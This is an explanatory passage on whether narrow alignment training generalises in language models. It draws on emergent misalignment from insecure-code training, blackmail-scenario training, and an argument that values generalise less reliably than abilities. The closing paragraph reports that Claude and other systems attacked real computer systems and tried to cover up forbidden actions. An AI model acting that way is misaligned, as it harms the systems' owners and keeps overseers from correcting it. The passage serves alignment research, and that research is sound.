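In Anthropic's experience with its own models, narrow training often fails to generalise, although emergent misalignment might suggest that it always does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey heads a research team and is summarising its experience without giving a figure. The summary agrees with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training directly on scenarios like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

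Models trained on bad answers about cars also gave bad answers about money, whereas training models to behave well in blackmail scenarios had little effect outside similar scenarios. Both sets of training data look equally narrow, so we can't predict how far a behaviour will spread just by extrapolating from the data. Good behaviour can spread too. After OpenAI made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers back to zero. But that model was returning to behaviour it had already learned, which may be easier than acquiring a new character.

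Alignment researchers have argued that abilities should generalise more reliably than values. If training leaves a model with a faulty rule for logarithms and the model uses it to design a bridge, the calculations will contradict one another or the simulated bridge will collapse, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. If training instead leaves the model with a slight wish to make people dependent on it, no calculation or test can contradict that wish, so the model has no reason to correct it unless it already wants to. This would explain why a model could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, where a computer checks every line, even though its developers could not rely on its character in unfamiliar situations.

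The argument is plausible, but it concerns systems that can examine and change themselves, and none of the experiments above tests it. If correct, it would also make Claim C harder to apply, because the trend would depend on the kind of feedback a model receives after training as well as on the data. Lindsey's team has shifted towards problems of this sort. Lindsey says this is partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and because developers need to be able to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.
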